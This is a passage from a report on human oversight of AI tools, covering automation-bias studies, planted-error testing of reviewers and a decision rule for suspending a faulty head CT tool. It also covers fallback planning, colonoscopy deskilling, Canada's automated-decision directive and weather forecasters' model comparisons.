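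Specialists do not always defer to AI advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which dermatologists judging skin images relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, and mostly on themselves. In the paper's own pilot study, the participants, most of them nurses, reported less trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. An overseer may have doubts and not act on them, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

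Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

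Physicians given error-free advice scored 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors did no harm on the three error-free cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not make these physicians safe reviewers.

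Experts miss some kinds of error much more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in a children's emergency department where a language model drafted discharge documents for 58 patients. Clinicians edited 48 of the drafts. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the record didn't support, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. None of the errors left in the final records was seriously consequential.

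Sensitivity probably explains most of that difference. An invented statement stands out to someone who has just seen the child, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation can look plausible. A hospital that counted edits would have concluded that its reviewers were attentive, and missed that they rarely corrected one type of error. If a model update had doubled the number of wrongly expanded abbreviations, the clinicians who signed the documents would have been unlikely to report a problem.

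### When the AI's label creates its own evidence

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes two online experiments, with 223 physicians in total, that tested whether reviewers learn from results. Each physician decided whether to treat each of 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease, and immediately saw whether that patient recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the treatment and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

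In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". Physicians treated 89 per cent of the patients with that label and 56 per cent of the others. They later rated the treatment's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

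The other 118 physicians assessed a treatment that did nothing, since 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other, when the correct rating was zero.

The physicians' treatment decisions helped to hide the fault. An average physician in the first experiment treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others, and would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. The labels seemed right because the physicians had treated more of the patients labelled "highly sensitive". To detect the fault, they had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups. An overseer could make the same mistake with any risk score that influences treatment.

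The setting was artificial, and the physicians could learn about the disease only from the AI and the outcomes. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable in that position. No group received the same labels from a human colleague, so the experiments do not show that a wrong label is more persuasive when it comes from an AI.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made that comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient.

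Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. Their own marks were on average 1.58 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.38 when they thought the suggestion came from a colleague. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. The supposed source made no significant difference for the lenient mark.

Both groups had the same student work and the same list of correct answers, so they should have been equally able to detect a wrong mark. The AI label seems to have made teachers less willing to correct a harsh mark, but this effect was small compared with that of the suggestion itself. Even when the suggested mark was attributed to a colleague, teachers on average left nearly half of a three-point error uncorrected.

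Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to belief in the AI's competence. This explanation is shaky because teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions. Each teacher also marked only one piece of work, so could not notice that a grader was consistently harsh.

### Independent information and judging first

The Allegheny result suggests giving reviewers a source of information that the fault cannot affect. For a head CT tool, this could be the original images and the patient's earlier scans; for an AI scribe, it could be the recording. Reviewers also need time to use it. Discharge clinicians could presumably have checked an abbreviation against the chart, but they had no reason to do so from the sentence they were reading.

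A different remedy, which adds no new information, is to have people make their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. The evidence on it conflicts. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups. One group worked without AI. The other two judged 12 classroom scenarios with AI recommendations, six of which were misleading. One of these two groups recorded its own answer before it saw the recommendation.

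When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high in the group that judged first. If the other group had been right 50 per cent of the time, the group that judged first would have been right about 66 per cent of the time. When the recommendation was good, judging first made no significant difference, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest drop in accuracy.

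The kind of advice may explain why Yan found a benefit and Schlicker and colleagues did not. A well-written recommendation about a quiet pupil can change how a trainee sees the whole scenario, and answering before seeing the advice guards against that. A one-word verdict on a heart sound is much less able to change the trainee's view. Schlicker's participants also had a reason to abandon their first answers, because they believed the AI was 96 per cent accurate. Answering first is probably worth the time when an AI writes persuasive text. Neither experiment, however, gives reason to expect that it would reveal a malfunction.

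### Uncertainty displays, nudges and training

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw two behavioural nudges, which are cues that change how people see a choice without restricting it. One showed the model's accuracy on a benchmark. The other showed a rating of the advice on each case as a number and a traffic light, based on the average of ratings by three other language models.

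The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best direct evidence for any of these remedies in physicians, but Qazi and colleagues tested the two cues only together, so nobody knows which one helped.

 

The accuracy figure is riskier than the traffic light for each case. A benchmark score describes the system as it was when someone tested it, so it gives people false reassurance during a malfunction. The figure shown to Schlicker's participants was out of date by the second block. A traffic light can respond to a fault, provided that the models behind it do not share the fault. The errors in this trial were probably easy to detect, because the researchers had planted them and the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Other models may be more likely to share the mistakes that a language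 model makes by itself.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Overall, though, they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, partly because they overrated their own judgment. A display of AI predictions should therefore help people tell good advice from bad, since a general warning to be careful could make them reject more of both.

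*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines the legal implications of the EU rule that overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone looks like weak protection, since the physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice even after their 20-hour course.

### Feedback

The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues misjudged the treatment even though they received immediate and accurate feedback on all 60 patients, which is far more than most clinicians get. A summary of the outcomes might have helped them more than seeing each one separately, because they would not have had to keep four running totals in their heads. For the average physician in the first experiment, the summary would have shown that about 19 of 27 treated patients recovered in one group and 12 of 17 in the other, or roughly 70 per cent in both. Vinas and colleagues did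 not test such a summary.

Reviewers could also get feedback on their own decisions. Each month, a radiologist could learn how many of their overrides a second reader upheld and how many of the tool's errors they missed. They need both figures because they will tend to challenge everything if they hear only about missed errors, and to stop challenging the tool if they hear only about needless overrides.

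### Planting known errors

A hospital can test its own reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Airport security does something similar, using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The experiments on heart sounds, written cases and classroom scenarios all planted errors, but none tested whether doing so regularly keeps reviewers alert.

For the head CT tool, staff could take archived scans with a confirmed diagnosis, attach a wrong AI result to some of them, and mix them into the overseer's review batch. Archived scans are safer than live ones because missing a planted error cannot harm a patient. The batch also needs archived scans with correct results, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

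Planted errors should resemble the errors the system really makes. If the children's emergency department had planted only unsupported statements, its clinicians might have caught about 80 per cent and looked like excellent reviewers, but with only wrong abbreviations they might have caught nearer 27 per cent. The planted errors should also run in both directions, since the Greek teachers treated harsh and lenient marks differently.

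A small test measures a reviewer's catch rate only roughly. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. With 35 of 50, the range narrows to between 55 and 82 per cent. Even a rough rate helps to estimate how many real errors there were, including those reviewers missed. If reviewers who catch 70 per cent of planted errors find seven real errors in a month's sample, the sample probably contained about ten.

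Catching individual planted errors tests only case-level oversight. To test whether an overseer would recognise a malfunction, the hospital could replay several weeks of archived cases in which the tool's results worsen from a date the overseer doesn't know. The hospital would record whether the overseer reports a fault, how many cases that takes, and whether they identify the affected scanner or patient group. Some replays should contain no change. An overseer who reports a fault in eight of ten failing replays has done well if they also report one in only one of ten unchanged replays, but if they report one in six of the ten unchanged replays, their detection rate mostly reflects a tendency to report faults whether or not there is one.

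## Deciding whether to keep, restrict or suspend the system

An overseer who suspects that a head CT tool has failed usually has to act before anyone knows the cause. Leaving a faulty tool running puts patients at risk, but suspending a working one can too, because staff then depend on a fallback that may be worse. The right decision therefore depends on both the tool and the fallback.

### Checking the alarm

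Suppose the monthly blind review finds ten errors in 100 scans, or four emergency doctors complain in one week that the tool left bleeds far down the reading list. The overseer should first check that the problem is real. After a review, a second radiologist can reread the ten scans, mixed with some that the first reader marked as correct. The overseer should also ask whether the reviewers or the sampling method changed that month. After complaints, the overseer should ask whether the four doctors are describing four patients or one, and whether someone had just reminded staff to report problems. Complaints can reveal a problem but not how common it is. Reviewing 50 recent scans chosen at random takes about two and a half hours and gives a rough estimate of the error rate.

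The next step is to sort the errors by scanner, age group and date to find out which cases are affected. If six of the ten errors come from a scanner that supplies a tenth of the scans, chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce six or more in only about one in 6,800 reviews. Three of the ten would be much weaker evidence, because chance would produce three or more in 7 per cent of reviews, and an overseer who checks ten scanners will often find one that looks this bad by chance.

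Staff can then look for the cause. A good early test is to rerun a stored set of scans. If a tool that should always give the same answer to the same scan now gives different answers, its software or settings have changed. If the answers are the same, the cause is probably something else. The stored scans should go through the same steps as live ones, or the test will miss a fault in the step that prepares the images.

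| Possible cause | How to check | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compare recent images and data fields with those from launch | Repair the data feed; keep the tool off the affected scanner |
| Software change | Rerun stored scans; read the update log | Go back to the previous version |
| Population | Compare the error rate within each patient group with its baseline | Adjust the threshold, or restrict the tool |
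| Way people use it | Watch users at work; look for patients outside the intended use | Change the instructions, training or access |

Guan and colleagues say that applying the same correction to every fault is like treating a patient without a diagnosis. They describe a pneumonia risk model that failed when used at a new hospital. Researchers traced the failure to differences in the two hospitals' policies for admitting patients to intensive care, a cause that a search for corrupted data could easily have missed. Finding such a cause may take weeks, so the overseer should decide how to protect patients in the meantime.

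### Choices short of suspension

The mildest choice is to keep the tool running and investigate. This makes sense when the evidence is weak and the possible harm is small. The overseer should still set a date for deciding again, because a temporary arrangement can otherwise last for months.

Adjusting a threshold is quick and can work well if the tool still ranks cases correctly. Suppose developers trained a sepsis model where 10 per cent of patients had sepsis, and a hospital uses it where 20 per cent do. If the disease looks the same in each patient, the model's predicted odds are too low by a factor of

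(0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 2.25

If patients with a predicted risk of 16 per cent have a true risk of 30 per cent, a hospital that wants an alert at a true risk of 30 per cent should lower its threshold from 30 to 16 per cent. Guan and colleagues recommend this kind of correction when a disease has become more or less common. The correction won't help if a new scanner has blurred the images, because the tool has then become worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

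Restricting the tool means withdrawing it from the cases it handles badly, such as scans from one machine, and keeping it for the rest. The hospital has to know which cases the fault affects. It also needs a technical way to stop the tool from running on them, since busy staff will forget a rule sent only by email.

In a second reading, a person checks each case before anyone relies on the tool's answer. If the head CT tool leaves 900 of 1,000 scans unflagged each month, a radiologist could look briefly at each of the 900 soon after it arrives. At one minute per scan, that takes 15 hours a month.

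### When suspension is right

Let N be the expected harm from the system when it works normally, M the expected harm when it malfunctions, and F the expected harm from the fallback, all over the same period. Let p be the probability that the system is malfunctioning. Keeping it in use has an expected harm of (1 − p)N + pM, and suspending it has an expected harm of F. Suspension is better when

(1 − p)N + pM > F

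which rearranges to

p > (F − N)/(M − N)

The top of the fraction is the harm done by suspending a healthy system. The bottom is the extra harm done by a malfunction.

If every error does the same harm, the hospital can compare error rates instead of harms. Suppose the head CT tool is wrong on 5 per cent of scans normally and on 10 per cent when it malfunctions. If the fallback is wrong on 6 per cent of scans, the hospital should suspend the tool once the probability of a malfunction exceeds (6 − 5)/(10 − 5), or 20 per cent. If the fallback is wrong on 8 per cent, the threshold rises to 60 per cent.

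An alarm rarely makes it certain that the system is malfunctioning. The alarm set at ten errors in 100 scans sounds in 2.8 per cent of normal months and 55 per cent of months in which the error rate has doubled. Suppose a malfunction that doubles the error rate begins in 2 per cent of months. In 10,000 months, a malfunction would begin in 200, and the alarm would sound in about 110 of those. It would also sound in about 276 of the 9,800 normal months. The probability of a malfunction after an alarm is therefore 110 ÷ 386, or about 28 per cent.

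So the same alarm justifies suspension with the better fallback but not with the worse one. At a 28 per cent probability, the expected number of errors in the next 1,000 scans is about 64 with the tool, 60 with the better fallback and 80 with the worse one. Since the better fallback would avoid only about four errors per 1,000 scans, an overseer could take a day to check the evidence with almost no increase in expected errors.

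The number of errors is more informative than the fact that an alarm sounded. If x is the number of errors in 100 scans, the odds of a malfunction are the odds before the review multiplied by

(0.10/0.05)ˣ × (0.90/0.95)¹⁰⁰⁻ˣ

| Errors in 100 scans | Probability of malfunction | If the fallback's error rate is 6% | If the fallback's error rate is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | Keep and investigate | Keep and investigate |
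| 11 | 25% | Suspend | Keep and investigate |
| 12 | 42% | Suspend | Keep and investigate |
| 13 | 60% | Suspend | Too close to call |
| 14 | 76% | Suspend | Suspend |

These probabilities all assume the 2 per cent chance of a new malfunction in an ordinary month. If staff updated the scanner software the week before, and one in five such updates causes a fault, the probability of a malfunction after ten errors is 66 per cent instead of 14. That is high enough to suspend the tool even with the worse fallback. The overseer should read the log of recent changes at the start, because it takes only a few minutes and can reverse the decision.

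The rule can weight errors by how much harm they do. Suppose a hospital counts a missed bleed as 20 units of harm and a false flag as one. In a normal month, the tool misses five bleeds and raises 45 false flags, for a total of 145 units. A fault that adds 50 false flags raises the total to 195, while one that adds five missed bleeds raises it to 245. If the fallback does 160 units of harm, the threshold for suspension is a 30 per cent probability of the first fault or a 15 per cent probability of the second.

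The rule also works for part of a service. Take the scanner that supplies 100 of the 1,000 monthly scans and on which the tool's error rate may have jumped from 5 to 25 per cent. For that scanner alone, the threshold is (6 − 5)/(25 − 5), or 5 per cent, with the better fallback and 15 per cent with the worse one. A modest suspicion is enough to take the tool off one machine. If the fault is real, restriction also beats both extremes:

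| Action | Errors a month, fallback at 6% | Errors a month, fallback at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool everywhere | 70 | 70 |
| Suspend it everywhere | 60 | 80 |
| Suspend it on the faulty scanner only | 51 | 53 |

Suspending a malfunctioning system is never right if the fallback is worse, so a hospital in that position needs a better fallback. A hospital whose fallback is better than the system working normally should reconsider whether to use the system at all.

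The rule's weak point is its inputs. Nobody knows M until the fault has happened, the 2 per cent is a guess until the hospital has years of records, and F ought to include some confusion caused by switching. The calculation is still useful because the hospital can do it in advance and write down which error counts lead to which action. An overseer who sees ten errors then doesn't have to invent a policy under pressure, or defend one to a manager who would prefer to wait.

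### Fraud scores early in the pandemic

Some organisations have no acceptable alternative to their system. FICO, a credit scoring company, supplies software that about 9,000 financial institutions use to detect fraud on two billion payment cards. The software scores each transaction from 1 to 999, with higher scores meaning that fraud is more likely. The Reuters report *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans* (Dave, 2022) describes how the software recommended refusing millions of legitimate purchases when shoppers moved online early in the pandemic. Online purchases had historically involved more fraud, so the surge pushed scores up.

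FICO had 20 analysts who constantly monitored its systems, and automatic alarms alerted them to the unusual buying. According to Scott Zoldi, the company's chief analytics officer, habits were changing too fast to rewrite the software. FICO instead advised its US clients to raise the score above which they reviewed and rejected transactions from 850 to 900. Consumers faced few refusals.

Suspending the system would have been a poor choice, since no bank has the staff to check every card payment by hand. Changing the cut-off was quick, and the banks could reverse it once spending habits settled. FICO said that the change spared clients from reviewing 67 per cent of the legitimate transactions above the old cut-off. It also said that, in the first six months of the pandemic, clients detected 25 per cent more of the total fraud than expected in the United States and 60 per cent more in the United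 Kingdom.

All of these figures come from FICO, which had an interest in presenting the case favourably. Dave doesn't explain how the company worked out what to expect, or report how much fraud went through with scores between 850 and 900. A higher cut-off cannot catch more fraud by itself. If the change improved detection, it presumably did so by giving reviewers more time for the most suspicious transactions. The case is better evidence that a quick, temporary adjustment is feasible than that this one was the best available.

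Unlike a bank, Zillow, a property marketplace, could stop doing the task it used AI for. It had bought homes based on an algorithm's price forecasts, and in November 2021 it announced a $304 million writedown because it had paid more for homes than it could resell them for. The company said the AI could not keep up with the market, and it stopped buying and selling homes. A hospital cannot stop reading head scans, so it has to prepare a fallback in case it suspends its AI system.

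### What makes a fallback usable

A fallback needs enough staff to run it on the day the system is turned off. Suppose an AI scribe saves doctors five minutes per patient, and ten doctors each see 20 patients a day. Without the scribe, the clinic needs nearly 17 more hours of doctors' time a day. If managers have already used the saved time to book more patients, the clinic will have to cancel appointments, shorten its notes or keep people waiting. The resulting harm belongs in F, and the clinic will underestimate it if it measures only how accurately doctors write notes without the scribe.

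The fallback should also be independent of the fault. If a scanner update has altered the images, an older version of the head CT tool may fail in the same way, and so may another company's tool. A sepsis score that nurses calculate by hand isn't independent either if they copy the laboratory results from the same faulty record that the AI used. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had a better fallback, because they could still consult the correct records when the risk scores were wrong.

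Shared faults change the suspension rule. Let F₀ be the fallback's expected harm when nothing is wrong, and F₁ its expected harm during the malfunction. Suspension is then right when

p > (F₀ − N) ÷ [(F₀ − N) + (M − F₁)]

With N at 5 per cent, M at 10 per cent and an independent fallback at 6 per cent, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent, as before. If the fault also raises the fallback's error rate to 9 per cent, the threshold becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50 per cent. Suspending the faulty tool then lowers the error rate by 1 percentage point instead of 4, so the overseer needs stronger evidence of a fault to justify it.

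Staff also have to be able to do the work without the system. A hospital can't assume that they still can, even if they did it well before the system arrived.

### Colonoscopy without AI after routine use of AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues studied what happened to the examinations done without AI after that. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the results.

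In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

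One possible explanation is that doctors come to rely on the marks. Zhou mentions an experiment with colonoscopy videos in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on. A doctor who gets used to searching less may keep searching less when the AI is off.

The study was observational, however, so the patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds time trends and the season as possible explanations. A larger share of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, but that difference should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it. The study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount, and there was no sign of a fall in advanced adenomas.

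The results of the examinations with AI are another reason for caution. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives their detection rate as 25.3 per cent, which is also below the rate before the AI was introduced. The difference could be due to chance. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the fall in the unassisted detection rate had nothing to do with skill.

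A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of an AI tool (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require laboratory results.

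| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. Their detection rate afterwards was also higher than at the start, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the patients they saw. Among the experienced doctors, three had lower rates at the end than at the start and three had higher rates. The result doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28 to 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

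The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI. Yuichi Mori, a senior author on the Polish study, also worked on the Norwegian one, so the disagreement is not simply between rival groups. A more recent review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence inconsistent.

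The first days after a hospital suspends a tool probably resemble the Polish situation, because its doctors were using AI until the day before. If the loss is real but temporary, doctors working without the tool will perform worst just when the hospital starts to depend on them. The Norwegian trial's results could hide such a dip because they are averaged over the whole period after removal.

Having staff work without the system now and then, as is usually advised, is sensible but may not be enough to keep them in practice. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell. A hospital should also measure how well staff perform without the tool, perhaps every six months, and use the latest figure in the suspension rule. If their error rate without it has risen from 6 to 8 per cent since launch, the threshold for suspension has risen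 from 20 to 60 per cent, and a plan based on the old figure could lead to the wrong decision.

### Canada's contingency requirement

Canada's federal government has required fallbacks for some automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support decisions about people, such as eligibility for a benefit or permit. An earlier wording, quoted in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023), called for contingency plans or backup systems in case the automated system was unavailable. The 2023 version instead required recovery strategies and business continuity plans. It divided systems into four levels by their likely impact and applied this requirement only at the higher levels.

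If a continuity plan applies only when a system is "unavailable", a crash obviously triggers it. But a system that wrongly rejects benefit claims is still running, so the plan doesn't take effect until someone decides to turn the system off. A plan for crashes may also rely on the same data as the system, which is fine after a power cut but useless if the data are wrong. A department that wants its plan to cover malfunctions should write down who can declare one and on what evidence.

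The requirement may no longer be in the directive. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat proposed removing it because government security policy already covered continuity planning. The proposed wording in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) omits it and adds a duty to record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use them to find and correct problems. For malfunctions, this duty is arguably more useful than the one it would replace, since it helps staff discover that they need the fallback. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its summary of the changes, in *Progress on AI in government*, mentions better testing and monitoring but not continuity plans.

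Another clause in the 2023 version required departments to obtain and keep every released version of the proprietary software in their automated systems. A department that has kept last month's version is much more likely to be able to return to it after a bad update. Many hospitals use software that the provider hosts and updates remotely, so they would need to negotiate a similar right in the contract.

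### Returning the system to use

A suspended system should pass several tests before staff rely on it again, because each test catches a different kind of failure.

| Test | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Rerun the cases that exposed the fault | A repair that does not work |
| Rerun stored cases that the system used to get right | New errors caused by the repair |
| Test hard cases, and each important group of patients or devices, separately | A weak spot hidden by a good average |
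| Run the system on live cases without showing staff the results, and review a random sample blindly | A fault in the live data that stored cases do not contain |

The second test matters most after a provider retrains the model. Guan and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data makes a model worse at what it learned before. Performance on rare conditions and small groups of patients is especially vulnerable. A head CT tool retrained on images from a new scanner could do well on those images but begin to miss an unusual type of bleed that it used to catch.

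Shen and colleagues recommend testing on several independent datasets that include enough hard cases, and reporting results separately by difficulty. They also warn about the mix of cases, which affects what share of a tool's flags are right. If a tool correctly identifies 95 per cent of scans with a bleed and 95 per cent of those without, and half the test scans have a bleed, 95 per cent of its flags will be right. If only one scan in ten has a bleed, as at the hospital, 68 per cent will be right. A provider that reports only the result from the evenly split test would make the repaired tool look much more reliable than the radiologists will find it.

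The pass mark should be stricter than the alarm that staff use in ordinary months. With 200 scans, an alarm set at 17 errors rarely sounds when the tool is working normally, but a tool that still has a 10 per cent error rate will make fewer than 17 errors 21 per cent of the time. That chance of passing is too high for a tool that has just failed. If the hospital allows at most 13 errors, a tool that is still faulty will pass only 6 per cent of the time, and a properly repaired one will pass 87 per cent of the time. At three minutes a scan, the test takes ten hours. The head CT tool receives 1,000 scans a month, so staff could collect the sample in about a week.

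The suspension rule also applies to deciding when to turn the tool back on. If the overseer thinks there is an even chance that the repair worked, and the tool then passes its test, the probability that it is still faulty drops from 50 to about 6 per cent. This is well below the 20 per cent threshold for a fallback with a 6 per cent error rate. For a fallback with an 8 per cent error rate, the threshold is 60 per cent, so the rule would favour turning the tool back on even before the test. A hospital with a poor fallback will therefore feel pressure to bring a tool back early, but it can reduce the risk by adding a second reading until the test results arrive.

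The tool can return in stages, starting with the scanners that the fault never affected. If the repair changed the tool, staff should measure a new baseline, because the old one was measured on a different version. They should also restart any running total of errors at zero and review more scans than usual for the first few months. They should respond faster to a bad result in that period than they would have before the fault. If the tool has a 6 per cent chance of still being faulty, ten errors in the first 100 scans raise that chance to about 34 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the same result in an ordinary month. With the better fallback, a 34 per cent chance is high enough to justify suspending the tool again.

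## Telling users what is wrong and what to use instead

Suppose the overseer of the head CT tool has switched it off for one faulty scanner and left it running on the others. This protects patients only if the people who relied on the tool find out. A radiologist who still expects the tool to move urgent scans up the reading list may leave a scan from that scanner unread for hours, even if it shows a bleed.

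### A notice people can act on

In this example, staff updated the software on scanner 3 on Monday 2 March. Between then and Friday 13 March, 37 patients had a head scan on it. Five had a bleed, and the tool flagged only two of them. If a tool normally misses 5 per cent of bleeds, it would miss three or more in a group of five less than once in 800 groups. The hospital could send either of these notices to its radiologists, radiographers and emergency doctors.

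| What users need to know | Vague notice | Useful notice |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs the fault affects | "The head CT tool may be underperforming." | "Head scans from scanner 3 only. We checked the other scanners and found the usual number of errors, so keep using the tool there." |
| Since when | "Recently." | "Since the software update at 7 am on Monday 2 March." |
| How the outputs err | Nothing | "The tool missed three of five bleeds. We have seen no increase in false flags." |
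| What to use instead | "Please exercise clinical judgment." | "The tool is off for scanner 3. Radiographers: phone the duty radiologist after every head scan. Duty radiologist: look at the scan within 15 minutes." |
| What to do about past decisions | Nothing | "A second radiologist is rereading all 37 scans and will finish by 6 pm tomorrow. We will phone the treating doctor about any missed bleed. If one of these patients worries you now, phone us first." |
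| When the next update will come | "In due course." | "Noon on Monday 16 March, even if we have no news." |

A radiologist who receives the vague notice can do little except trust the tool less. The radiologist will probably also challenge correct results more often across all 1,000 monthly scans, even though the fault affects only 100 of them.

Users need to know which kind of error a tool is making because that determines which outputs they can still rely on. If a tool misses bleeds but raises no extra false flags, a flag is still a good reason to read the scan promptly, but the absence of a flag is no reassurance. If it raises extra false flags but doesn't miss bleeds, users can still take reassurance from an unflagged scan but should treat a flag as a weaker reason to hurry. This matters most when the hospital keeps a faulty tool in use with a second reading of the scans.

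The date the fault began determines which old cases someone has to check. If the hospital knows only that the fault is recent, it must either reread too many scans or risk leaving some out. An extra month would add 100 scans from scanner 3, or five hours of reading at three minutes each. For a tool that only reorders a list, the main harm from past errors is delay, which nobody can undo. But if an AI scribe wrongly lists a blood thinner in a note, the error stays in the patient's record, and other doctors may act on it for years. A notice about a faulty scribe should therefore identify the affected notes and name the person who will correct them.

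The overseer should send the first notice without waiting to find the cause. Users can work safely without knowing why the tool is unreliable on scans from scanner 3, as long as they know that it is. But they may not see an email. A radiologist who starts work on Saturday night may have been off since Wednesday, so a short version of the notice should also appear in the reading software beside every scan from scanner 3.

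### How American forecasters compare models

A forecaster predicting next week's weather can choose from several computer models, which often disagree. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service's Weather Prediction Center compare the models and publish which they prefer and why, so that other forecasters can use the advice.

The practice long predates AI models. *About the Model Diagnostics Discussion*, an archived page from the Hydrometeorological Prediction Center (as the centre was then called), describes a bulletin in which one meteorologist evaluated the models' starting data, reviewed their trends and biases, and explained how their forecasts for the next 84 hours differed and which to prefer. The bulletin came out twice per shift, day and night.

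The bulletin's later format stated the model preference in one line. On 24 December 2019, the Weather Prediction Center's *Model Diagnostic Discussion* (2019) gave the preference as "Non-CMC blend", with "Above average" confidence. This meant leaving out the Canadian model (CMC), which had placed a low-pressure system near Baja California farther southwest than the other models did. The separate bulletin ended in August 2020. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 20-58* (2020), model preferences now appear in discussions of heavy rain and snow for the first three days, and in a longer-range discussion for days three to seven.

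On 4 November 2026, forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center were assessing a storm system leaving the Southwest. Recent runs of the GFS, the main American physics-based model, showed a deeper, faster-moving system, which could have meant much more rain across the South. The center's *Extended Forecast Discussion* (2026) instead recommended a combination of European and Canadian models and machine-learning guidance, which did not support the GFS forecast. It still mentioned the heavier rain as a possibility but gave it less weight.

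The bulletin tells readers which output to doubt, how it is probably wrong and what to use instead. This is closer to case-level oversight than to a malfunction report, because the GFS was working and had only produced an unlikely forecast for one storm. The bulletin was also a judgment made before the outcome was known, and the GFS forecast could have turned out to be right.

A bulletin from 19 March 2026 comes closer to system-level oversight. The Weather Prediction Center reported that the global models had been moving weather systems east from the Rockies too fast. For one system due that Sunday, every global model had made this mistake in previous days, including the AI models, so switching from a physics model to an AI model would not have helped. The forecaster explained the consequences, such as warmer weather in the East and a slower storm across the Northeast, and recommended averages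 from three centres' ensembles, which are sets of runs of the same model with small differences between them. The forecaster added that single model runs, including AI runs, were still useful from about day five for most of the eastern two-thirds of the country.

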